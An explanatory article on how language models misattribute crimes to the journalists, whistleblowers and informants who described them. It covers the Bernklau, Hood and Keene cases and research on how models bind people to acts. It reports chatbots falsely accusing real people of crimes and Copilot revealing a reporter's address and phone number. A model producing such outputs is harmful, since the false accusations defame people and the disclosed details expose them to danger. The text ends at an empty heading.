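# Do language models attach described wrongdoing to the people who describe it?

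## What the error is and where it can arise

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes attribute a crime or a bad trait to the wrong person. In one form of this error, a journalist, witness or whistleblower describes wrongdoing, and the model's answer presents that person as the culprit. An invented sentence helps to distinguish this form from similar errors: "Anna Weber reported that Karl Brandt, a client of the lawyer Jonas Thiel, defrauded widows."

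Weber is the describer, the person who tells or writes about an act. Brandt is the subject, the person the text says did the act. Thiel is a bystander, anyone else named in or near the text who neither did the act nor described it. Weber may be mistaken and Brandt may be innocent, so the question here is whether an answer directs the accusation at the same person as the source does.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who defrauded widows.

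| Answer | Kind of answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Brandt, Thiel's client | Correct | The answer matches the source |
| Anna Weber | Describer error | The act moved from the subject to the describer |
| Jonas Thiel | Bystander error | The act moved from the subject to a bystander |
| Karl Brandt, a retired teacher in another city | Name collision | Two men with one name became one man |
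| Karl Brandt, who also poisoned his business partner | Fabrication | No source accuses anyone of poisoning |

Describer errors, bystander errors and name collisions of this sort are all misattributions, because the model takes an accusation made against one person in a source and applies it to someone else. A fabricated accusation doesn't come from any source.

Each of these errors can seriously harm people. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) recounts a describer error in which Microsoft's Copilot linked the German court reporter Martin Bernklau to crimes he had covered. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, claiming that an AI-generated search summary falsely presented him as a convicted sex offender. He said the false statements came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac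 files civil lawsuit against Google*. If so, a shared surname was enough to cause a collision. MacIsaac has since ended the suit, Turtle Island News reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

Name collisions are hard to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true of somebody. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave five language models retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for biographies of people with ambiguous names. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. A standard measure of accuracy, which splits a text into single facts and counts the share that Wikipedia supports, gave this biography 100%. Their replacement first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks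 each group against one person's page. Two of the models scored 8% to 16% lower under the new measure. The models date from 2023, but the weakness in the standard measure does not depend on the model. Checking facts one at a time can pass both "Karl Brandt taught for thirty years" and "Karl Brandt defrauded widows" even when they are true of different people.

In fabrication, unlike misattribution, the alleged wrongdoing does not appear in the sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a review of responses to AI incidents, includes a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In another case, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real legal case between a gun-rights foundation and Washington state's attorney general. The output instead described a lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, a US radio host, of embezzling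 the foundation's money, although he had no part in the real case, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Walters sued OpenAI and lost when a Georgia court granted the company summary judgment in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* summarises the ruling, in which the judge accepted that the output was false but reasoned that this user knew ChatGPT might fabricate information.

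An accusation that seems to have no source may be about someone else with the same name, so anyone who wants to call it a fabrication has to search for it elsewhere first. General classifications of model errors make a somewhat different distinction. *HAD* (2025), for example, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from statements that nobody can verify, and it puts confusion between individuals in the same class as confusion between time periods or events. That is reasonable for a general error detector, but it doesn't specify who was blamed or what part that person played in the story.

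### Wrong acts and wrong judgements

The model may make a false claim about what Weber did ("Anna Weber defrauded widows") or an unfair judgement of what she is like ("Anna Weber seems dishonest"). A researcher can check the claim against the article, but the judgement is harder to test because the article doesn't establish how honest Weber is. The researcher would have to compare the model's ratings of Weber and of a similar reporter who wrote about, for example, a flower show.

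A model could also name Brandt as the fraudster every time and still rate Weber as less trustworthy for having written about fraud. People do something like this, which psychologists call spontaneous trait transference, but that does not show that language models do it too.

Chatbots have produced hostile judgements of a real reporter. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes how Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology journalist, published an account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which went by the name Sydney. Readers later sent him screenshots of other chatbots, some with no connection to Bing, giving unusually hostile answers about him. One generated a long attack on his failings as a person and a reporter that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". The case illustrates a model's judgement of character, but it is poor evidence of trait transference because Roose took part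 in the conversation he described and the attack accused him of manipulating Sydney.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, a unit that is often a word or a piece of a word. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the prediction depends on the user's query and the part of the answer already generated. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

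Given the sentence about Weber followed by "The person who defrauded widows was", a model might assign a probability of 0.95 to "Karl", 0.02 to "Anna" and 0.02 to "Jonas" (the figures are invented). Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, in line with the probabilities, so the same question can get the right name on most tries and a wrong one occasionally. Once "Anna" is in the answer, the model predicts every later token from text that includes it, and a fluent account of Anna's fraud may become the most likely continuation.

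The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of connected units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a network on an enormous body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using more specific material, such as radiological images, or rewards for outputs that people prefer. The information the weights retain from this training is the model's parametric memory. It has no separate entry for each person, so no one can simply find the entry for "Weber, Anna" and correct it.

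Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular text. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. To answer reliably from Weber's sentence, the model needs some internal link between the fraud and Brandt. Researchers call this link binding and look for it in the activations.

One of their tools is the probe, a small classifier that predicts one specific piece of information from a model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand sentences like Weber's, label each with the name of its subject, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about who did the act, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal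 connection to the output, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge similar care about what the presence of information proves. Researchers usually then alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Three places where the error can arise

A describer error can first arise when the model processes text in the prompt. If a user pastes in Weber's article and asks for a summary, the model has all the information it needs, so a describer error means that it failed to connect the act with the right person. Linguists call the person who does an action its agent and the person it is done to its patient. Swapping the two reverses the meaning but keeps the same words, as in "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied such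 pairs in four models that are small and old by current standards. The models' overall representations of the sentences reflected grammatical form more than the roles of agent and patient, but some attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, captured the roles well.

Weber's sentence is more complicated because it describes one action inside another. Weber is the agent of "reported" and Brandt is the agent of "defrauded". A describer error assigns the outer verb's agent to the inner verb, so that Weber becomes the agent of "defrauded".

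Errors can also arise in recall, when a user asks "Who is Anna Weber?" without supplying an article and the model has only its parametric memory to draw on. If the training text contained hundreds of fraud stories under Weber's byline and little else about her, her name would have appeared mostly alongside words about fraud. If that association led the model to say that Weber has a criminal record, this would be a describer error, even though the model could handle any one of those articles correctly if a user pasted it in.

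The last place the error can arise is when a system assembles an answer from search results. Many chatbots combine a model with other software, including web search. Developers use retrieval to find relevant documents and give them to the model, hoping to ground the answer, that is, to make it depend on those documents instead of parametric memory. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, describe the usual sequence. A rewriter rephrases the question. An embedder converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retriever finds the stored passages with the most similar vectors, a reranker sorts them by relevance, and a generator, itself a language model, writes the answer. Some systems leave out the rewriter or the reranker.

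The error about Weber could arise at several of these steps. The rewriter might add "fraud" to a neutral question about her. The retriever might return a passage that contains her byline and the charges but not the paragraph that names Brandt, or it might mix in pages about another Anna Weber. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found in *AmbigDocs* that the models of that time often merged information from documents about different people or things with the same name. The generator could also attribute the charges to Weber even when it receives the right passage.

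It is unclear how often the error starts before the generator. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of five open-source retrieval systems. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had at least one faulty stage before the generator. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports more failures by the generator than in the evidence: cases in which the system had found relevant evidence and the generator ignored it made up 28.4% on medical questions and 42.3% on a set of Wikipedia questions, against 7.0% and 5.8% for failures of the evidence itself. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an early fault need not be what made the answer wrong. Naveed and colleagues found that more than a third of the runs with a faulty stage still ended in a correct answer. Neither study looked specifically at accusations against people.

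A model that uses search can still draw on what it learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "parametric leakage" for answers that come from a search-backed system's training instead of the retrieved pages. The paper tests for this by asking questions whose answers are known to be absent from the document collection, so any substantive answer must lack support there. A false claim about Weber could therefore come from the model's training even if it appears beside links to accurate articles.

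A published false answer rarely shows which of the three places the error came from. "Anna Weber defrauded widows" reads the same whether the model mishandled her article, recalled an association or combined the wrong search results. A screenshot may show links, but not the rewritten query, the passages that reached the generator or the activations. Methods for tracing the source of an error need that hidden material. Naveed and colleagues use logs of the calls between stages. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each token among seven sources inside the model, including the query, the retrieved text and the layers associated with stored knowledge. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the need for access. Its detectors were trained on the internal signals of a small open model but also worked on answers from GPT-4.1-mini, whose internals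 are not public. Such a detector can flag a doubtful answer but does not show how the answer was produced.

Most public explanations of real cases are therefore inferences. MacIsaac's account of the other man's articles is one, and Nieman Lab's explanation of the Bernklau answer rests on articles that "must presumably" have been in the training text. An outsider can narrow down where an error arose by asking the same question with search off, with search on, and with the original article pasted in, repeating each version many times because the choice of tokens is random. This works only if the system hasn't changed since the error. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* records that after the Norwegian case, ChatGPT began to search current news articles for information. So repeating the man's question today would test a different system.

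## Reporters, informants and whistleblowers named as culprits

In three published cases, a person who had written about or reported a crime says that an AI system presented them as the criminal: a court reporter in Germany, a whistleblower in Australia and a former prison informant in the United States. The reporter had no part in the crimes he covered. The other two cases are harder to interpret because the whistleblower had worked for one of the companies involved and the informant had a criminal record.

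### Martin Bernklau and Microsoft Copilot

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades and later wrote a blog about culture. In 2024 an advertisement drew his attention to Copilot, and he decided to see what answers people would get from it about his articles. In a German television report, which the video translation company alugha has transcribed in English, he recalled typing in only his name and home town.

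Copilot's answer described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen area who had been charged with abusing children and wards. According to the answer quoted in heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, he had confessed in court and was ashamed. In the television report, Bernklau also recounted an answer about a 37-year-old drug addict of the same name who had taken hostages and had a criminal record. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot also described him as having escaped from a psychiatric hospital and as an unscrupulous mortician who exploited grieving women.

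Bernklau asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father. Copilot answered that he was, and that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his full address, telephone number and directions to his home.

According to heise online, the child molester, the psychiatric escapee and the swindler of widows were all defendants in cases that Bernklau had reported on. The answers fit that explanation because they give his age as both 54 and 37, and the ages and the courtroom remorse read like descriptions of separate defendants with the reporter's name put in. Matching each answer to the article about that defendant would strengthen the evidence for the explanation.

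It is less clear how the names got switched. Copilot combined a language model with Bing search results, so the error could have come from an association between Bernklau's byline and crime in the training text, or from how Copilot handled the search results. heise online pointed out that lawyers and judges, whose work also puts their names close to those of defendants, could have the same problem, though theirs would be a bystander error.

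Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the public prosecutor's office in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. He also turned to the data protection authorities. After an official from the Bavarian office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but they came back about three days later. When the television reporters approached Microsoft, the company referred them to its terms of use, which rule out liability for Copilot's answers.

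After the story was in the news, The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was and got a correct reply, based on the broadcaster's report, that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Most of the links given as sources were irrelevant, with one leading to a video about the Nuremberg trials and another to a footballer singing the German national anthem. By late September 2024, Nieman Lab reported, Microsoft had set up an automatic response stating that Bernklau was not guilty of any of the accusations. Both changes could have happened without the underlying model getting any better at telling a reporter from a defendant, because Copilot had a new article to draw on when The Decoder asked, and the later response was one Microsoft had prepared about one man.

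Ibrahim reported in May 2026 that Bernklau's attempt to take legal action had initially failed. That may refer to the prosecutor's refusal or to a later attempt.

### Brian Hood and ChatGPT

In the early 2000s Brian Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. He told the authorities that officers of his company and of another subsidiary, Securency, were paying bribes to win banknote-printing contracts abroad, according to iTnews' *Reserve Bank whistleblower alleges ChatGPT defamation*. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage. Hood later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne.

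Fortune (2023) reported that constituents began telling Hood that ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He told Australia's ABC News that when he tried it himself, it said he had faced very serious charges, been convicted and spent 30 months in jail. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, ChatGPT also falsely said he had pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a foreign official. Hood's lawyers said, according to Crikey, that ChatGPT told users he had been found guilty over bribes to officials in Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Nepal between 1999 and 2004.

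A guilty plea differs from a finding of guilt, but both accounts may be accurate because ChatGPT's answers vary. Hood had never been to prison, and he said he was the one who had raised the alarm.

This is a describer error, but its cause is harder to identify than in Bernklau's case. Hood worked at a company whose officers paid bribes, so a model might confuse him with a guilty colleague even if he had never reported anyone. The question may also have contributed. Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, describes it as a question about Hood's role in the Securency scandal, which already suggests that he was implicated, whereas Bernklau's prompt contained nothing about crime.

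On 21 March 2023, Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, an early step in an Australian defamation claim, and gave the company 28 days to correct the errors. James Naughton, one of the lawyers, complained that ChatGPT gave a false sense of accuracy because its answers had no footnotes, so readers could not see what they were based on. He thought Hood might claim more than $200,000. Jason Bosland, a media law specialist at the University of Melbourne, said the claim had almost no chance of success because a 2010 US law prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments.

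Wilding reported in February 2024 that Hood had decided not to sue because it would be difficult to fight a company based in the United States and to prove that enough people had seen the false answers to justify substantial damages. By then the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 no longer produced the error. OpenAI might have blocked the claim, trained the newer model on text that included the many news stories about Hood's complaint, or built a model that made fewer mistakes of this sort.

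### James Keene and Google's AI Overviews

James Keene's case is the most complicated, partly because he did go to prison. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to work for the FBI as an informant in prison, in exchange for a pardon, and helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, and Keene's own conviction was removed from his record. Keene described all this in a memoir, which became the Apple TV miniseries *Black Bird*. These details come from a federal court ruling that the legal scholar Eugene Volokh quotes at length in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

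Keene is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear with its search results. He alleges that at least four of them made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. The first three allegedly appeared after a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and the fourth after "Is Jimmy Keene still alive".

| Alleged statement about Keene | Keene's own record | Possible connection with Hall |
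|---|---|---|
| Serving life without parole for multiple convictions | A ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy | Hall was the convicted man in Keene's story |
| Serving life without parole for murdering three women | No murder conviction | The FBI was investigating Hall as a suspected serial killer |
| Convicted of drug trafficking | Close to his guilty plea, though the conviction is no longer on his record | None needed |
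| Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Out of prison | Depends on where Hall served his sentence |

If the allegations are accurate, the murder statement is the strongest sign of a describer error, because nothing in Keene's record resembles killing women, which is the subject of his memoir. The life term and the location may also have come from Hall, but checking this would require Hall's prison record, since the court's account of the background does not give his sentence or prison.

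The third statement is different because a model could produce it without confusing Keene with anyone, which also makes Keene a less clear example than Bernklau. Text about Keene would mention prison, drugs and a guilty plea even if he had never met Hall, so a model that gives him a longer prison sentence might be distorting his own history. It is much harder to explain a sentence for murdering three women that way.

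Each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. If the system retrieved that page, the model probably made the mistake while writing its summary, but the link does not prove this, as the Copilot footballer case shows.

Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June 2025. Google allegedly apologised each time and blamed the statements on errors by its AI.

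On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let the case go ahead on the first, second and fourth statements. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the Overviews contained. Durkin decided that Keene had alleged enough to show that an ordinary reader would take the statements as fact. Google had argued that a disclaimer warns users that Overviews may include mistakes. Keene's side answered that his lawyer saw no disclaimer in test searches, and Durkin left that dispute for later. Google also argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin thought many ordinary users would have no reason to do so, and that the citations made the summaries look more dependable.

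Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October 2026. He now alleges that false statements kept appearing long after he complained. According to the complaint, the claim about a life sentence in Butner reappeared on 15 June 2026, another Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" on 8 July, and one on 27 September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". An Overview the next day allegedly described a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin.

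Most of these newer statements look like exaggerations of Keene's own past and have no obvious connection with Hall. If Keene is right about them, Google's system made at least two kinds of mistake about him, and stopping it from attributing Hall's crimes to him would not stop it from exaggerating his past.

The complaints to Google matter legally because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must show that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He argues that Google had seventeen months of warnings. The amount he wants is unclear, because the first page of the amended complaint mentions at least $2.5 million, but in a later passage he asks for what appears to be $250 million. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny published its report on 15 October.

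### Similar accusations with different origins

The stories of Bernklau, Hood and Keene each have a real culprit. Bernklau's articles covered defendants, Hood's disclosures concerned company officers, and Keene's memoir was about Hall. There is no real culprit in the case of Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT accused of embezzlement. Nieman Lab suggests that his name came up because his show, *Armed American Radio*, promotes aims similar to those of the gun-rights foundation in the real lawsuit. This might explain why ChatGPT named him, but it doesn't explain where the embezzlement claim came from.

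The Georgia court that ruled against Walters had specific reasons to think that the journalist who questioned ChatGPT knew not to believe its answer. He had seen it produce fictional answers before, he had accepted a warning about incorrect output, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not provide the information he wanted. When Google relied on that decision in Keene's case, Durkin replied that someone doing an ordinary Google search is in a very different position. The two courts reached different results because the readers were different. The difference did not depend on whether the accusation had been moved from someone else or made up, so the outcome of a defamation case is a poor guide to what kind of error a model made.

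In LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May by a regional court in Munich, the accusations were really about other companies. The case concerned a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, searches for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, frequent name changes and bills for services after telephone calls that had never taken place.

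The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention either publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies under suspicion. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google produced nothing specific to contradict it. Google did point to poor customer reviews of one publisher that complained of late deliveries and bad service. The Overviews may therefore have mixed genuine complaints about one company with accusations against others, although the court found the reviews did not support the claim about subscription traps.

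The published version of the ruling leaves out the other companies' names, so readers cannot tell whether this was a name collision, in which similar names caused the confusion. The accused businesses were publishers, but nothing in the ruling suggests that they had published anything about the scams. Their profession alone is not enough to class this case with Bernklau's as a describer error.

The court held Google directly responsible because the Overviews made claims that the linked pages did not contain. Like Durkin, it rejected the argument that readers could check the links. It issued the injunction even though newer Overviews no longer made the accusations and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google had given no binding promise, and the court could not rule out that the old claims would return, as they had for Bernklau. Each breach could cost Google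 up to €250,000. The ruling was interim, and the court refused some of the prohibitions the publishers had asked for.

The law professor Jonathan Turley is a borderline case. According to Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI*, in 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal, named him as the accused, and made up news articles as evidence. Turley wrote an opinion piece about this, and when someone put the same query to Microsoft's Bing, it repeated the accusation and cited his piece as proof. There was no real harasser for Bing to confuse him with, but it used his own account of a false accusation as evidence against him, which is close to what happens to people who describe real wrongdoing. Writing publicly about such an error can give a search-based system another page on which the name and the crime appear together. In Bernklau's case, however, later answers about him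 drew on news coverage and described the accusation as false.

### How much published cases can prove

Bernklau's case is good evidence that describer errors happen, though it has fewer independent sources than the amount of coverage suggests. heise online and The Decoder both relied on the German broadcaster SWR. One version of the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists only The Decoder's report, so the three accounts are not independent confirmations. Microsoft's behaviour is better evidence, because the company had little reason to prepare an automatic response about accusations its product had never made.

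Coverage of these cases also contains mistakes. Nieman Lab wrote in September 2024 that Walters had "successfully sued" OpenAI, months before the court ruled against him.

The cases are not enough to estimate how often the error occurs, because the number that reach the news also depends on how many questions people ask about those who describe wrongdoing, how often someone notices an error and how often that person makes it public. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask ten million such questions. If one answer in 1,000 contains the error, there are 10,000 errors, and three become news stories if the press reports three in 10,000. If one answer in 100,000 contains the error, there are 100 errors, and three become news stories if the press reports three in 100. The first error rate is a hundred times the second, but both result in three news stories.

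People notice these errors mostly when they already know the truth. Bernklau looked himself up, Hood heard from constituents, and Keene alleges that relatives and friends saw the Overviews about him. An employer or landlord who got a similar answer about a stranger would have no reason to doubt it and might never mention it. These three were also unusually likely to attract attention, as a journalist, a mayor and the subject of a television series. A witness from a fraud trial ten years ago is much less likely to appear in the news.

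Counts of lawsuits are narrower still. In *Large Libel Models*, a running collection of posts at Reason, Volokh counts two suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. The law firm Haynes Boone refers to only a handful of reported cases, most of them settled or ongoing. In one, a name collision, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Such counts mix different kinds of error and leave out anyone who decides that suing would be too difficult. They would leave out Hood even if he had lived in the United States, because he never filed a suit.

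The cases also cannot show that people who describe wrongdoing are more likely than others to be falsely accused. News stories don't cover chatbots correctly identifying court reporters, and the false accusations against Walters and the Munich publishers did not depend on anything they had reported. To find out whether reporting on crime raises the risk, researchers would need to ask the same systems the same questions many times about crime reporters and about similarly prominent reporters on other subjects, such as sports, and count the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

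## How a model keeps track of who did what in a text

Published cases rarely show what happened inside the model, but laboratory experiments can, because researchers can examine an open model's activations. Most of these experiments use short artificial texts about harmless facts, such as who lives in which country. They still test the ability a model needs when a user pastes in a crime report and asks who committed the crime.

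Suppose a text says, "Brandt defrauded widows. Lenz forged passports." A model that represented only the names and the acts could not distinguish this text from "Lenz defrauded widows. Brandt forged passports." It must also represent which name goes with which act, a challenge known as the binding problem. The model can't rely on its weights for this, because this may be the first text to connect Brandt with fraud, so it must represent the pairs in its activations.

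### Matching tags

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an influential account of how a model tracks which details in a text belong to which person. In the paper's main task, a text stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model had to name the city of one of them. The paper proposes that the model attaches matching tags, called binding IDs, to the two members of each pair, such as Alice and France. The tags contain no information about Alice or France and only mark that the two belong together.

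In their notation, e is an entity (here a person), a is an attribute (here a country) and k is the number of the pair, counting from zero. The activations are then:

- for the entity, f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- for the attribute, f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Each f is a vector that represents the person or country itself, each b is a tag, and the model adds the two together. In the invented text, Brandt's name would have the activations f_E(Brandt) + b_E(0), and his act would have f_A(fraud) + b_A(0). Lenz and the forgery would have the tags b_E(1) and b_A(1). To answer a question about Lenz, the model retrieves the act whose tag matches hers.

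If this account is right, changing only the tags should change the answers. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe a tag directly, but they could estimate the difference between two tags. They took the activations for the second country in many texts, subtracted those for the first country, and averaged the results. The particular countries average out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the activations for France gives

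f_A(France) + b_A(0) + b_A(1) − b_A(0) = f_A(France) + b_A(1),

so France now has the tag that matches Bob's. Subtracting the difference from the activations for Thailand gives Thailand the tag that matches Alice's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, an early open model, then answered in line with the original text.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
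|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same size instead | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model nearly always give the other person's city, although the text had not changed. Swapping them on both sides restored the original pairs. The random vectors had almost no effect, so the reversal did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

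The exchange deliberately causes a misattribution. A model can represent every name and every fact correctly and still connect them wrongly. But because the researchers changed the connections themselves, this does not establish that the same thing happens when a model, without intervention, attributes wrongdoing to the person who described it.

Tags can also be too alike for a model to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in LLaMA-13b, a smaller model, with ones they chose. When the two pairs had very similar tags, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Accuracy recovered when the tags were further apart.

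The model seems to use the same tags in many tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took tag differences from other tasks and used them in the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Differences from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy, but those from a task whose attributes were several tokens long gave only 47%. This is a reason for caution about news, which describes acts in phrases rather than single words. They also found a question-answering task in which the model did not use these tags. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later extended the work with probes that read whole propositions from activations.

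### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt worked with two or three pairs at a time. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of twenty clauses such as "Ann loves ale" and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

- **Positional:** the model works out where in the list the relevant clause is and retrieves the answer from that place.
- **Lexical:** the model uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieves whatever goes with it.
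- **Reflexive:** the model uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own word.

These models need the reflexive mechanism because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activations for "Tim" can't include information about tea, which comes later. A model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the word whose activations include information about Tim, but it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a name whose activations include information about tea. "Who defrauded widows?" poses the same difficulty if the article names Brandt before it mentions the fraud. Models may therefore rely heavily on the reflexive mechanism to answer questions about culprits, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test crime stories.

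To separate the mechanisms, researchers ran a model on two lists, an original prompt and a donor prompt. They then replaced the activations at the end of the original prompt with those from the end of the donor prompt.

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Donor | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

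Without the transplant, the model should answer "tea". If it answers "jam" with the transplant, it has used position, because the donor question was about the second clause and jam is in the second clause of the original. An answer of "ale" points to the lexical mechanism, because Ann loves ale in the original list. An answer of "pie" points to the reflexive mechanism, because pie was the donor's answer.

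In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, position almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last clause. When it indicated a clause in the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other mechanisms contributed much more. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer came at the beginning of its clause, and the lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came at the end.

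Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed this as a formula for Y_i, the score that the model gives to the answer in clause i:

Y_i = w_pos × N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] × 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] × 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, and the w terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one clause. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so a positional signal for the tenth clause also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses such as the ninth and eleventh. The curve is wider in the middle of the list than at the end. This blurring appears as lists get longer and resembles people's better memory for the beginning and end of a list. The formula describes the blurring but doesn't explain its cause.

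The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real output, where 1 means identical. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50).

The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. All nine were tested on two tasks, and two of them on all ten. The mixture also depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images matched content.

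In a round-up of twenty court cases, a blurred positional signal would tend to move a crime to the defendant in the next case. It gives the model no particular reason to blame the reporter. Longer texts could make such errors more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, the pattern held up well at first. As the filler approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The filler contained no people for the model to keep track of, whereas the paragraphs between two defendants in a real article often mention lawyers, witnesses and police officers.

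### Traces of the previous person

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied what happens to information about one person when a text moves on to the next. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied a trait, such as honesty or patience. They then trained probes to identify the traits from the model's activations at the end of each sentence. The probes almost always identified the current character's trait and also did well on the previous character's.

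If an article describes a fraudster and then his lawyer, the activations for the lawyer's sentences may also contain information about the fraudster's dishonesty. This could lead to a bystander error, but the model keeps information about the current and previous characters largely separate. The probe weights for "this character is honest" and "the previous character is honest" had a correlation of only 0.11.

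The model also didn't use the leftover information to answer questions about individuals. In one experiment, Alice was tall and Bob came after her in the list. Altering the activations for Alice's sentence changed the model's answer about who was tall, but altering those for Bob's sentence had no effect. The leftover information did help with comparisons, such as who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

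Keeping track of who did what is harder when two people share one object, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to connect two people with "food" in two different ways. An accusation can also take this form, as in "Weber exposed and Brandt committed the fraud." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with which object, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, mostly handled the shared object correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models may bind people to facts in a more sophisticated way, but nobody outside the companies can inspect their activations to check.

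### Agents and patients

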